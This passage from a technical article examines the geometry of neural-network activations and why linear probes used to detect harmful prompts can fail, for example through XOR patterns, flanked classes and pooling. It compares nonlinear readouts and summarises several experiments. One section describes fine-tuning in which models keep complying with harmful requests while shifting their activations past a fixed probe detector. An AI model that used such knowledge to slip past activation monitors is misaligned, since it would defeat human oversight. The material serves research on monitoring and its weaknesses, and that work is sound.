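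Whether this generalises depends on the number of training examples n, the length of the signal s, the standard deviation of the noise σ and the number of dimensions d. If n·s⁴ is large enough compared with σ⁴·d, the network's error rate on new data is close to p, the lowest possible. If n·s⁴ is too small by comparison, the error rate stays above p by a fixed amount. The training loss approaches zero in both cases, so a nonlinear network can also fit its training data perfectly without learning the pattern. If s is halved, the network needs 16 times as many examples.

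Earlier work found the same condition for linear logistic regression on linearly separable classes. By this measure, a two-layer network learns XOR about as efficiently as a linear model learns an easier problem. The theorem assumes small starting weights and far more dimensions than examples. It also assumes that the network trains on the XOR label, whereas a language model mostly trains on predicting text, without a harm label at each layer.

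### Ingredients that come before the label

A flanked class can appear in early layers simply because the network has computed the ingredients of a label but not yet combined them. Statements about cities are a good example. Suppose that one axis measures how closely a city and a country are associated, and another measures whether the whole statement is true:

| Statement | True | Association axis | Truth axis |
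|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan | no | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in France | no | +1 | −1 |

True and false statements both appear at each end of the association axis. If the network also has an axis for the word "not", the result is XOR, because a statement is true when either its city and country belong together or it contains "not", but not both. A linear probe can separate true statements from false ones once the network has computed the truth axis.

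*The Geometry of Truth* reports a change of this kind in LLaMA-2-13B, an older open language model. In early layers, true and false separate in opposite directions for plain and negated statements, as an association axis alone would produce. In the middle layers the two directions are at right angles, as they would be if both axes were about equally strong. In later layers they line up, as they would if truth dominated. These patterns appear in plots of the activations' main directions of variation. Marks and Tegmark didn't test whether a probe fitted on both kinds of statement fails in the early layers, so the XOR reading of the observed rotation is a plausible inference.

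The same could happen with harm. An early layer might represent "disable" and "smoke alarm" separately, and only a later layer might represent that disabling a smoke alarm is dangerous.

### Two features on one axis

A network that is short of dimensions could also store two features on a single axis, one by sign and the other by magnitude. For example, it might place prompts as follows:

- Benign statements are at −3.
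- Harmful statements are at −1.
- Harmful questions are at +1.
- Benign questions are at +3.

The sign of a prompt's coordinate on this axis encodes whether the prompt is a question, and a linear probe can classify this perfectly. The magnitude encodes whether the prompt is benign, but the harmful prompts lie between the two benign groups, so every linear score on this axis has an AUROC of 0.5 for harm. The next layer can recover the harm label with two ReLU units, so sharing an axis saves a dimension but requires a little extra computation.

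The arithmetic shows that this is possible, but the idea that language models store harm this way is only a conjecture. They have thousands of dimensions and may have a better way to save space. According to the superposition hypothesis, which *The Geometry of Truth* also mentions, networks give features directions that are not quite perpendicular. Features then interfere slightly, but each keeps its own direction, which a linear probe can find. Axis sharing is more likely in a small classifier with very few dimensions, and easier to check there.

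### Combining tokens

Researchers can also create the arrangement when they reduce a prompt's token activations to one vector. Suppose an axis measures how alarming each token is in context. Every token of a recipe request is at −3, every token of a request for a murder scene is at +3, and a harmful request has half its tokens at each value. Averaging would put the harmful request at 0, between the two benign ones, even though none of its tokens is at 0.

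Taking the largest value of each coordinate across tokens can produce an XOR arrangement. In "put out a fire", one token may carry the feature for stopping something and another the feature for danger. The maximum keeps both features but loses how they relate. The four requests about fires and smoke alarms then sit exactly at the corners of the square, even if the last token already represents the combined meaning.

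These examples are also conjectural, since they show what pooling can do rather than what it does to real prompts. A researcher can check whether pooling causes a probe to fail by fitting the probe on single-token activations and on pooled activations from the same prompts. If it fails only on the pooled activations, pooling is responsible.

### Why the output favours a linear form

The last step of a classifier computes a weighted sum for each class, so the network can classify examples correctly only if the activations just before that step are linearly separable by class. Alain and Bengio argue that the cross-entropy loss directly promotes linear separability at the last layer, and that separability in earlier layers is only a by-product.

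Although linear separability was only a by-product of training, it increased very regularly with depth in the networks tested in 2016. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, the linear probe's error rate was 99% on the raw image, 94% after the first block, 67% after the tenth and 31% after the last. It rose only once, by one percentage point. No layer can add information about the image, so the improvement must come from a change in how that information is represented.

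Some of this improvement doesn't require training. On handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the layers of a network with random weights reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. A probe's success at a middle layer is therefore weak evidence that training made the network represent the concept there.

*Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) shows mathematically that minimising the average cross-entropy loss involves two tasks. The layers before the decision must keep as much information about the category as possible, and the decision step must turn that information into accurate probabilities. In wide networks, the first task also stretches the activation space near the boundaries between categories. The decision step can only take weighted sums, so it needs the information in a linear form. The first task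 alone doesn't require this, because the three groups in a row already contain almost all the information needed to tell the classes apart.

Language models compute each token's score as a weighted sum of the normalised final activation. Suppose a chat model begins its reply with "Sorry" when a request is harmful and "Sure" when it isn't. The difference between the two tokens' scores is also a weighted sum, so at the last layer, at the position where the reply begins, some direction must separate the two kinds of request. More precisely, it separates requests the model refuses from those it answers, so it matches a researcher's harm label only as far as the refusals do. Earlier layers need not have such a direction for the argument to hold.

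### A label the model doesn't need

The pressure applies only to distinctions that affect the output. Other labels can remain hard for linear probes to read, as happened with a model trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs, and a move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves alone. Nonlinear probes could read the colour of each square from the model's activations, but linear probes did poorly.

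Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained the difference by changing the label. Instead of asking whether a square was black, white or empty, they asked whether its disc belonged to the player about to move, belonged to the opponent, or was absent. At the last layer, the results were:

| Label | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
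|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | 74.4% | 98.3% |
| Mine, yours or empty | 99.5% | not reported |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same pattern. Linear probes' accuracy is near 75% for colour at every layer, while their accuracy for ownership rises from 90.8% to 99.5%.

A disc's colour is an XOR of ownership and turn. Black plays on odd turns, so a disc is black when it belongs to the current player or the turn is even, but not both. Most of a probe's 75% accuracy probably comes from the empty squares, which make up about 46% of the board when averaged over a game. A probe that recognised all of these and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 73% of the time.

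Predicting legal moves requires information about which discs belong to the player whose turn it is, but not separate information about their colour. Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the model uses ownership. They added the probe's directions to the model's activations to change a disc's represented owner, and its predictions then averaged 0.10 errors against the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the change.

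This is the clearest demonstration that a linear probe can fail to recover a label even when the label is almost fully recoverable from the network. It also suggests probing instead for a related label that is more useful for the model's task. Whether a dataset's definition of "harmful" is more like ownership or more like colour for a given chat model is an empirical question. Representing its own refusal policy linearly is useful for a model trained to refuse, but doing the same for a dataset label that departs from that policy is less useful.

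### Clusters and linear separability develop differently

Density-peak clustering, like linear probing, can follow a class through the layers. It finds regions where activations are concentrated and assigns each example to one of them, without using labels. Doimo (2025) compared the two methods in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, a doctoral thesis completed in 2022. Doimo used the adjusted Rand index (ARI) to measure how well the clusters matched the true classes. The ARI is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones.

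The test used 90,000 photographs from 300 classes. In ResNet152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, the accuracy of linear probes rose almost steadily and peaked only near the output. The clusters developed much more suddenly. The early layers erased the structure of the raw images until the activations formed a single cloud at layer 34. Two peaks appeared around layer 97, one for animals and one for objects. The clusters hardly matched the 300 classes until the last few layers, where the ARI rose from 0.02 at layer 145 to 0.12 at layer 148 and 0.4 at layer 151.

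In a vision transformer with 24 blocks, the change was more gradual. Probe accuracy levelled off around block 11 for animals versus objects and around block 18 for the 300 classes. In both cases, clusters matching the labels began to appear some blocks earlier.

A linear probe can therefore find a class inside a single cloud, where clustering cannot. Doimo attributes this to the labels, which let a probe divide the data even where the density is uniform. When the three groups in a row are far enough apart, the opposite happens, and clustering recovers all three perfectly while every linear score has an AUROC of 0.5. This was unlikely near the output of Doimo's networks, which were trained to separate the 300 classes linearly there.

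The ARI would understate that success, because it is lower when a class is split between clusters. If half the examples are harmful and the benign ones are divided evenly between two clusters, recovering the three groups perfectly gives an ARI of only 0.75. A researcher looking for a flanked class should therefore check how pure each cluster is, as well as how well the clusters match the labels overall.

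## Readouts that recover the middle class, tested on a small network

Several standard nonlinear classifiers, used as the readout, can recover harmful examples that lie between two benign groups without relying on a later layer for the nonlinear step. In the running example, harmful examples centre on 0 and benign ones on −3 and +3, and each of these classifiers can reach an AUROC of about 0.96 or 0.97 when given only the flanking axis. Their performance differs when the 895 noise coordinates are included, because they need very different amounts of data to find that axis.

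### Distance from a centre

The simplest nonlinear readout is

s(x) = −‖x − c‖

where c is the average harmful activation and the bars stand for length. Examples close to c get the highest scores. On the flanking axis, c is 0 and the score is −|x|, which is the same fold that two ReLU units compute.

We can work out its AUROC exactly. A randomly drawn harmful example h is closer to zero than a randomly drawn example b from the upper benign group if b² − h² = (b − h)(b + h) is positive. The two factors are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 3 and variance 2, so each is positive with probability 0.983. Their product is positive if they have the same sign, which has probability 0.983² + 0.017² ≈ 0.967. The lower benign group gives the same figure by symmetry.

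No readout can score above 0.967 on this axis. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best ranking orders examples by the ratio of their harmful density to their benign density, and here that ratio falls steadily as |x| grows. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the distance score detects about half of the harmful examples, while a linear score detects almost none.

These figures change quickly when the distance includes irrelevant coordinates, because each one adds a random amount to the squared distance while the difference between the classes stays at 9.

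| Coordinates, including the flanking axis | AUROC of the distance score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.967 |
| 10 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.67 |
| 896 | 0.56 |

The problem with measuring distance from the centre is that it treats all directions as equally informative. More examples would not help, because the table already assumes that the researcher knows the centre exactly. A common refinement, the Mahalanobis distance, scales the distance in each direction by the harmful class's spread in that direction. This changes nothing in the running example, where harmful examples spread equally in every direction.

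### One Gaussian for each class

Quadratic discriminant analysis compares the spread of both classes. It fits a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud that may be stretched in some directions, to each class, and scores an example by the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities:

s(x) = −½(x − μ_H)ᵀΣ_H⁻¹(x − μ_H) + ½(x − μ_B)ᵀΣ_B⁻¹(x − μ_B) + constant

Here Σ_H and Σ_B are the covariance matrices of the harmful and benign classes. Because the matrices differ, the squared terms remain, and the readout can use the difference in spread to tell the classes apart. The squared terms would cancel if the matrices were equal, leaving Fisher's linear discriminant.

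On the flanking axis, both means are 0 and the variances are 1 and 10, so the score is

s(x) = −0.45x² + 1.15

This score is positive within 1.60 of zero. The benign class is two clouds, so a single Gaussian describes it badly, but the score still ranks examples as well as possible. The cut-off of 1.60 is close to the ideal 1.73, and balanced accuracy stays at about 0.91.

The noise coordinates have the same variance in both classes, so with unlimited data they would drop out of the score. With limited data they don't. Each covariance matrix has 401,856 separate entries in 896 dimensions, and a small error in each adds up to a large random contribution to the score. A standard approximation for large random matrices gives these results:

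| Examples per class | AUROC in 896 dimensions |
|---|---|
| 896 or fewer | no score, because the matrices have no inverse |
| 1,000 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 0.79 |

A few hundred examples, the usual supply for a probe, are therefore useless for a full quadratic discriminant on a raw activation.

The usual remedy is to reduce the dimensions first. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of examples varies most. In the running example, benign examples have a variance of 10 on the flanking axis and 1 elsewhere, so their first principal component should point roughly along that axis, given enough examples. With 100 benign examples, the component would be about 48° off the axis, and classifying examples by their distance from zero along it would give an AUROC of about 0.86. With 1,000, it would be about 18° off, and the AUROC would be 0.96.

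This works because the flanking axis happens to be the direction of greatest benign variation. Prompts to a language model also vary in length, topic and language, and any of these could produce more variation than the difference between the two benign groups. A researcher would then have to keep many components, or choose them using the labels.

### Several Gaussians for each class

A Gaussian mixture describes a class as several clouds instead of one. If p_H and p_B are the fitted densities, the readout is the log-likelihood ratio

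s(x) = log p_H(x) − log p_B(x)

With one harmful cloud and two benign ones, the score is 4.5 − log cosh(3x), where x is the position along the flanking axis and cosh(u) is the average of e^u and e^(−u). The score crosses zero at 1.73, exactly the best cut-off, because the mixture matches the shape of both classes.

The labels don't show which cloud each benign example belongs to. The usual fitting method, expectation–maximisation, starts from a guess at the clouds. It then repeatedly calculates the probability that each example came from each cloud and recomputes the clouds with those probabilities as weights. It can settle on a poor division, so researchers usually run it from several starting points.

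The researcher must also choose the number of clouds and how much their shapes may vary. If every cloud has its own full covariance matrix, the mixture needs more data than the quadratic discriminant, because each matrix is estimated from only part of a class. If all clouds are round and equally wide, only one centre per cloud has to be estimated, and the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions.

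### Neighbours and kernels

The k-nearest-neighbours readout scores x by the share of harmful examples among the k training examples closest to it. It fits no shape and assumes only that nearby activations usually have the same label. On the flanking axis, with plenty of examples and a suitable k, it approaches the AUROC of 0.967.

In 896 dimensions, the distance between two examples depends very little on their classes. The squared distance averages 1,792 between two harmful examples, 1,801 between a harmful and a benign example, and 1,828 between examples from the two different benign groups. Noise changes these squared distances by about 85, so it largely determines which neighbours are closest. In d dimensions, halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes about 2^d times as many examples, which is 1,024 times as many in only ten dimensions.

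A kernel classifier uses all the training examples and gives each one a weight:

s(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b

The kernel k measures how similar x is to the training example xᵢ, and fitting sets the weights αᵢ. With the kernel (1 + x·xᵢ)², the score is a weighted sum of all coordinates, their squares and their products, so it can produce the same curved boundaries as a quadratic discriminant. Without a penalty on large weights, it also has just as many quantities to learn.

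The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2), acts more like a smooth version of nearest neighbours. Suppose the classifier on the flanking axis has three reference points, with a weight of 1 at zero and −½ at each benign centre. An example at 0 scores 0.99 and one at 3 scores −0.49. The AUROC is about 0.96, slightly below the maximum, because the score fades towards zero far from all the reference points. An example at 6 scores −0.006, which is nearly neutral, even though it is further from the harmful group than either benign centre is. In a monitoring system, an unusual prompt could get an uninformative score for the same reason.

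### A small network as the readout

A network with one hidden layer learns its own directions. Its score is

s(x) = b + Σ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x + cⱼ)

where each hidden unit j has its own weights wⱼ and offset cⱼ. Two hidden units are enough to fold the flanking axis. Interpretability researchers often call this readout an MLP probe, for multilayer perceptron.

The network suits data in which a few directions carry most of the information, as they do when harmful examples lie between two benign groups. Meng and colleagues' theorem for XOR data shows that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, if the signal and the noise per coordinate stay the same. The theorem applies only to XOR data under particular training conditions, so it is only a guide to the case of three groups in a row.

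Doubling the number of dimensions affects the readouts very differently:

| Readout | Examples needed for the same accuracy after doubling the dimensions |
|---|---|
| Distance from the harmful centre | no number is enough |
| Quadratic discriminant with full matrices | about four times as many |
| Mixture of round, equally wide clouds | about twice as many |
| k nearest neighbours | roughly the square of the original number |
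| Network with one hidden layer | about twice as many, if the XOR theorem carries over |

All of these readouts, like linear probes, need held-out examples for a fair test.

### Flagging an input when any probe fires

Another way to go beyond a single linear probe is to use several and flag an input if at least one of them fires. With K probes, the rule is

flag x if w_k·x + b_k > 0 for any k from 1 to K

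Different probes can specialise in different kinds of harm, such as weapons or fraud. The rule classifies an input as benign only if it is on the benign side of all K boundaries. These inputs fill a polytope, which is a region with flat sides.

A polytope is convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If two benign examples p and q are both on the benign side of a boundary, their scores are both zero or less. Their midpoint's score is the average of the two, so the midpoint is on the benign side too. In the running example, a detector that passes −3 and +3 must therefore pass 0, where the harmful examples are. Adding more probes doesn't help, because each extra probe on the flanking axis can only cut off one end of the line. The best balanced accuracy stays at 0.70, the same as with one cut-off.

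The any-probe rule can solve XOR, however. The two benign corners of the square lie on one diagonal. Two parallel boundaries, one on each side of that diagonal, leave a strip that contains both benign corners, and each boundary cuts off one harmful corner. In general, a set of raw linear probes can separate finite sets of examples with this rule if no harmful example lies inside the convex hull of the benign ones. A single linear probe needs the stronger condition that the convex hulls of the harmful and benign examples don't meet.

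For three groups in a row, there are two remedies:

- Reverse the rule and flag an input only if every probe fires. One probe can fire below 1.73 and another above −1.73. The harmful region is now the convex one, and the balanced accuracy rises to 0.91.
- Apply a nonlinear step first. If the probes read ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) instead of x, the benign centres move to (3, 0) and (0, 3) and the harmful centre moves to (0, 0). The harmful centre is no longer between the others, and one probe is enough.

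The reversed rule has the opposite weakness, since it fails if a benign group lies between two harmful ones.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares detectors of this kind that use either one probe or several, usually 16, and read either raw activations or ReLU features. Every probe is trained to classify every token of a benign response as benign, while each token of a harmful response is assigned to one probe, which is trained to flag it.

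The study uses the detectors as training signals for language models, not as filters. It starts with two chat models that comply with harmful requests and fine-tunes them so that their responses score as less harmful. If the detector stays fixed, the scores improve but the model keeps complying, because its activations shift across the detector's boundary. Harmful compliance falls sharply if the detector changes along with the model.

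The table below gives average scores on 40 harmful requests, where 0 is harmless and 1 is full, useful compliance. Before training, the scores were 0.73 for Mistral 7B and 0.76 for a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals the researchers had removed.

| Model and treatment of the detector | One linear probe | 16 probes on ReLU features |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, detector updated at each step | 0.06 | 0.01 |
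| Mistral, detector refitted from scratch | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Llama, detector updated at each step | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Llama, detector refitted from scratch | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The larger detector scored lower in three of the four rows and higher in the last. The number of probes also made little difference. On Mistral, results for 1 to 64 probes on ReLU features largely overlapped, with a slight advantage for 64.

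A separate experiment on honesty used 100 prompts that pressed a third model to contradict its stated beliefs. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with one linear probe, 70% with 16 probes on ReLU features and 75% with 16 probes on raw activations. With 100 prompts, each percentage has a standard error of almost five points, so the last two are too close to rank.

These results don't test the convexity argument, because linear probes could already detect the harmful responses before fine-tuning. A linear probe separated them from benign responses with an AUROC of 0.88 in Mistral and 0.89 in Llama, and the larger detector did about equally well. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* therefore doesn't show whether 16 raw linear probes would miss a class that lies between two benign groups, although the geometry implies that they would.

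### A feature in the middle of a small network

*Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, a competition from the AI safety course provider BlueDot, provides a cleaner test. It gave participants a trained text classifier and asked them to find the one feature that it didn't represent linearly. A fixed sentence encoder turns each short text into 384 numbers. A five-layer network then predicts eight yes-or-no features, such as whether the text is a question or mentions a food, a country or a body part. The puzzle concerns a hidden layer of 64 ReLU units.

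One participant fitted a linear probe and a small network for each feature at that layer. For seven features, both readouts had an AUROC of at least 0.995. For "country", the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.487 and the small network 0.987.

The participant then tested the simplest explanation for the gap, that the country label was a Boolean combination of two other features, such as "food or person, but not both". The participant tried XOR, AND and OR on each of the 21 pairs of other features. The best of these 63 rules matched the country label 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. This rules out a label derived in this way, but the test doesn't measure the geometry of the activations.

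The next test assigned each text to the class with the nearer average activation and was right 49.5% of the time. The participant concluded that country texts have no single common centre. That doesn't follow, because comparing distances to two averages is a linear test. If we expand

‖x − μ₁‖² < ‖x − μ₀‖²

the squared length of x appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves a weighted sum of the coordinates. On the running example, this test also performs at chance, although the harmful examples form one perfectly compact group around 0. The result shows only that the difference between the class averages was of no use for classification.

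The length of the activation vector did better, with an AUROC of 0.79 when shorter vectors were scored as more likely to mention a country. The opposite scoring gave 0.21, because country texts had shorter vectors. Length is a crude measure here because it is the distance from zero, which can't be the middle of the data. After a ReLU, no coordinate is negative, so zero is at a corner of the available space.

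A general quadratic score improved on this considerably:

s(x) = xᵀAx + w·x + b

The matrix A holds a weight for every squared coordinate and every product of two coordinates. The participant first reduced the activations to eight principal components, which left 44 weights to fit instead of 2,144. Logistic regression on these terms had an AUROC of 0.973. The AUROC was 0.86 with two components and 0.99 with about twelve.

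The fitted matrix also shows the shape of the boundary. Any symmetric matrix can be broken down into perpendicular axes q₁, q₂ and so on, each with a number called its eigenvalue, so that

xᵀAx = λ₁(q₁·x)² + λ₂(q₂·x)² + …

A negative eigenvalue lowers the score as an example moves away from zero in either direction along its axis. One eigenvalue was −8.47, more than three times the size of the next. The squared position on this axis alone gave an AUROC of 0.944, so most of the country information was along that one axis, with country texts near the middle.

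That line was close to one the network already used. Its cosine with the linear probe direction for food was 0.87, while the cosines with the other six features were all below 0.4 in size. The participant therefore took the food direction itself, squared each text's position along it, and predicted country with an AUROC of 0.976. The sign of the position shows whether the text mentions food, and its distance from zero shows whether it mentions a country:

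| | No food | Food |
|---|---|---|
| No country | far below zero | far above zero |
| Country | just below zero | just above zero |

Food and country therefore share an axis, although the labels are almost unrelated. Of 1,500 texts, 49% of those with food mentioned a country, compared with 51% of those without.

The table also shows why another participant described the same layer as an XOR of country and food. Country texts are at the upper end of the axis among texts without food and at the lower end among texts with food. When that participant multiplied each text's position by −1 or +1 according to its food label, a linear probe's accuracy rose from 43% to 93%. Researchers could use the same check on language models by splitting prompts by a second feature and fitting a linear probe to each group. If the probes work but point in opposite directions, the second feature reverses the direction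 that encodes the first.

### How the network got this arrangement

BlueDot doesn't explain how it trained the model, so we can't conclude that the network stored two features on one axis because it ran short of dimensions. That explanation assumes ordinary training produced the arrangement. The puzzle page says only that most neural networks represent features linearly and that this one doesn't. One participant assumed normal training, while another suspected a special training objective that made country hard to read at exactly this layer.

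The network's other layers make the second explanation more likely. Linear probes for country were 99% accurate one layer earlier, 43% accurate at the puzzle layer and 96% accurate one layer later. The participant who suspected special training also examined the 64 values just before the ReLU. Of these, 53 were negative for nearly every text, and a linear probe on those 53 identified country with 98% accuracy. The ReLU set those 53 values to zero, which erased this linear copy and left only the version based on distance from the middle.

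It isn't obvious why ordinary training would produce a network that computes a feature linearly, places it where the next step will delete it, and then reconstructs it from a distance. Lack of space doesn't explain it either, since even the 11 remaining units outnumber the eight features. So the puzzle shows that one class can lie in the middle of another in a working network, and that simple nonlinear readouts can find it there, but it isn't evidence that networks develop this arrangement on their own.

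The participant who ran the tests on country also trained new networks with a penalty for making the feature linearly readable, and nonlinear readouts could still recover it.

### What a flexible readout's success means

If a small network predicts a label from new activations, those activations contain information about the label, but the original network may not use it. Suppose a layer stores two numbers on separate axes. A flexible readout can learn to compare the numbers' signs and detect whether they match, which is an XOR label, even if the original network never makes that comparison.

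Nonlinear probes for disc colour in the Othello model may have done the same by combining ownership with whose turn it was. Nanda recalls in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the success of these probes at first seemed like significant evidence for a nonlinear representation.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe learns by itself. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. For example, every "dog" might have label 7 and every "run" label 2. Because the labels are random, the network cannot have learned them, and a probe can only succeed by memorising each word's label. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

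In tests on ELMo, an older language model, Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes with hidden layers were not very selective. They identified parts of speech well, but they also did well on the random labels. Linear probes were nearly as accurate on parts of speech and much more selective.

A version for harmful prompts could give each topic a random label and test the readout on new prompts about the same topics. High accuracy would mean the readout can memorise topics, so it might also detect harm by memorising which topics were harmful in the training data. A test on new topics would then be more informative. In the running example, every example is independent and nothing recurs between training and testing, so any readout would score about 50% on new examples with random labels. An ordinary held-out test is therefore enough.

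The main reply to this objection is that it matters only for some purposes. An operator who wants to block harmful requests needs a detector that works on new requests, whether the network or the readout does the last step of the computation. The same applies to measuring how much information a layer holds. A weak readout can only underestimate that amount, so the most accurate readout gives the best estimate.

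This reply is sound for detection, but it can't support claims about what a network represents. Everything the activations contain about a prompt is already in its text, so a sufficiently powerful readout could do the interpretation itself instead of relying on the network's. Supporting the claim that the network itself keeps harmful prompts between two benign groups requires either a readout too simple to do this or an experiment that changes the activations.

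In the BlueDot network, the squared food score takes its direction from a probe fitted to food labels, so it can memorise almost nothing about countries. Its AUROC of 0.976 must therefore come mostly from how the activations are arranged.

The participant who examined the erased linear copy also changed the activations directly, using a plane instead of a single axis, with country texts near its centre and other texts further out. Moving texts without a country towards the centre changed the network's country prediction 82% of the time, and moving country texts outwards changed it 99% of the time. The other seven predictions changed in about 1% of cases. Giving every text the same average position in the plane reduced the network's accuracy on country to 50%, while accuracy on the other features fell by at most about two percentage points.

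## XOR combinations of features in language models

Someone may have arranged the BlueDot network's activations deliberately, so they are weak evidence about models trained in the usual way. In 2024, Sam Marks found that linear probes could usually read XOR labels from an ordinary language model, even for pairs of features that the model had no obvious reason to combine. This helps a researcher whose harm label is an XOR, but it also creates a new way for probes to fail, because a probe meant for one feature can learn that feature's XOR with another.

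### Marks's experiments

Marks used LLaMA-2-13B and 3,000 statements about the locations of cities. Half of the statements contained "not", and half began with "Alice:" and the other half with "Bob:". Each statement had three features: whether it began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. The XOR of the first two holds for Alice's statements without "not" and Bob's statements with it, a grouping that has no apparent use in predicting text.

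Marks fitted the probes to residual stream activations at layer 14, taken at the final full stop, using 80% of the statements for training and the rest for testing. With 2,400 training examples and 5,120 dimensions, the probes were guaranteed to fit the training set perfectly, but their accuracy on the held-out statements was also perfect or nearly perfect for every XOR that Marks tried. The result also held when the names came at the end, and for random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

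Marks ran two controls. The first subtracted the average activation of the plain statements from each plain statement's activation, and did the same for the negated statements. This gave the two groups equal means, so no linear probe could detect "not", but a linear probe could still detect the XOR of "Alice" and "not". The second control shuffled the model's weights. Probes could still detect the individual words, but the XOR probe did no better than 75%, which a linear boundary can reach by cutting off one corner of the square. Whatever made the XOR readable must therefore have come from training.

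Some probes on the shuffled model scored well below 50%, which made several readers suspicious. The likely cause was the small dataset. If true and false statements about India are equally common overall, a training set with more true ones leaves more false ones for the test set, so a probe that learns "India means true" does worse than chance. Marks repeated the tests on 10,000 examples to check this. The flaw lowers scores, so it can't explain near-perfect accuracy.

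Attempts to replicate the result were mixed. One researcher combined the Alice label with the sentiment of Amazon reviews in a different model. Probes for each feature exceeded 90% accuracy, but the XOR probe never passed 75% at any layer, though the researcher had low confidence in this early result. Another group tested Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, where the XOR probe passed 75% only at the last layer and at one stage of training.

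### How an XOR becomes readable

Some algebra shows what the model must do for an XOR to have a direction. Let m₀₀, m₁₀, m₀₁ and m₁₁ be the average activations for the four combinations, where the first digit is 1 if feature a is present and the second is 1 if b is. If the combinations are equally common, the difference between the means of the two XOR classes is

½(m₁₀ + m₀₁) − ½(m₀₀ + m₁₁) = ½[(m₁₀ − m₀₀) − (m₁₁ − m₀₁)]

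The right-hand side compares the shift that a produces without b to the shift it produces with b. If the shifts are identical, the two XOR classes have equal means and logistic regression learns nothing. Any difference between the shifts gives a direction along which the class means differ.

A linear probe can detect the XOR of a and b even when b changes the effect of a only modestly. Suppose a always moves the activation by 20 units, with noise of 1 unit in each direction, but b rotates this shift by 23°. The shifts with and without b then differ by about 8 units, so the means of the XOR classes are about 4 units apart. If b's own shift is at right angles to that difference, a linear probe can achieve an AUROC of 0.998.

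One reply to Marks offered the explanation that the model may just compute feature a slightly differently when feature b is present, without ever computing XOR as such. For example, an attention head copies information between tokens and divides a fixed total of attention among them, so a head that copies both features would copy each one more weakly when both are present.

The shuffled model is evidence against the simplest version of this idea, since its layers also mix features nonlinearly. In another commenter's test with random ReLU layers, XOR became readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature. Trained transformers often do store features redundantly. Marks instead favoured the explanation that the model computes many useful features that each correlate slightly with "a and b", and the probe adds them up. Marks acknowledged that near-perfect accuracy would still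 be surprising under this explanation. Nobody in the discussion had traced either mechanism in a real language model.

A model can't have a direction for every possible XOR of its features. N features have about 2^N XORs, including those that combine three or more features. A commenter used a theorem by Forster to show that making all of them linearly readable, for every possible input, takes roughly 2^(N/2) dimensions. For 25 features that is about 5,800, more than the 5,120 dimensions of LLaMA-2-13B. The theorem doesn't rule out directions for the XORs of all pairs, and 25 features have only 300 pairs.

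### A missing direction and a reversed probe

XOR can defeat a linear probe in two ways:

- The label is an XOR, and the network has no direction for it. The probe then fails even on new examples of the kind it was trained on.
- The label is a single feature a, and the network also has a direction for a XOR b. If b is absent from the training data, the probe may learn a XOR b by mistake. It then works perfectly until b appears, when it gives the opposite of the correct answer.

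The four combinations show how the reversal happens. In the last column, each of the two features adds 1 to the probe's score if it is true and subtracts 1 if it is false.

| a | b | a XOR b | In the training data | Score from a and a XOR b together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | yes | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| yes | no | yes | yes | +1 + 1 = +2 |
| no | yes | yes | no | −1 + 1 = 0 |
| yes | yes | no | no | +1 − 1 = 0 |

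In the training data, a and a XOR b always agree, so the data gives no basis for choosing between them. Marks argued that if both directions are equally strong, logistic regression will weight them equally. Their contributions then cancel whenever b is present, and the probe performs at chance.

Linear probes often transfer well to new data and get gradually worse as the data become less similar to the training set. If language models have a direction for the XOR of every pair of features, probes should instead fail very often on new data, because any training set holds many features constant, such as topic or writing style. For example, a sentiment probe trained on film reviews should fail completely on product reviews. In Marks's data, a truth probe fitted on Alice's statements worked on Bob's, but one fitted on plain statements transferred much less well to negated ones.

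The relative strength of the two directions can account for this. Suppose examples lie at +A or −A along the direction for a, and at +K or −K along a perpendicular direction for the XOR. The difference of means on the training data weights the two directions in proportion to A and K. When b is present, the scores are proportional to A² − K² if a is true and to the negative of that if a is false. With A = 3 and noise of 1 unit, the results are:

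| K, the strength of the XOR direction | AUROC without b | AUROC with b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.975 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.024 |

The probe's performance hardly drops until the XOR direction is more than half as strong as the direction for a. In LLaMA-2-13B, the XOR direction seemed weaker. The features "not" and "Alice" appeared along the first and third principal components of Marks's data, while their XOR appeared only from about the sixth onward.

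Adding examples with b to the training set prevents the reversal. If b is present in half of the examples with a and half of those without a, then a and a XOR b agree on only half of the examples, and the difference of means no longer includes the XOR direction. But the researcher has to know which feature to vary.

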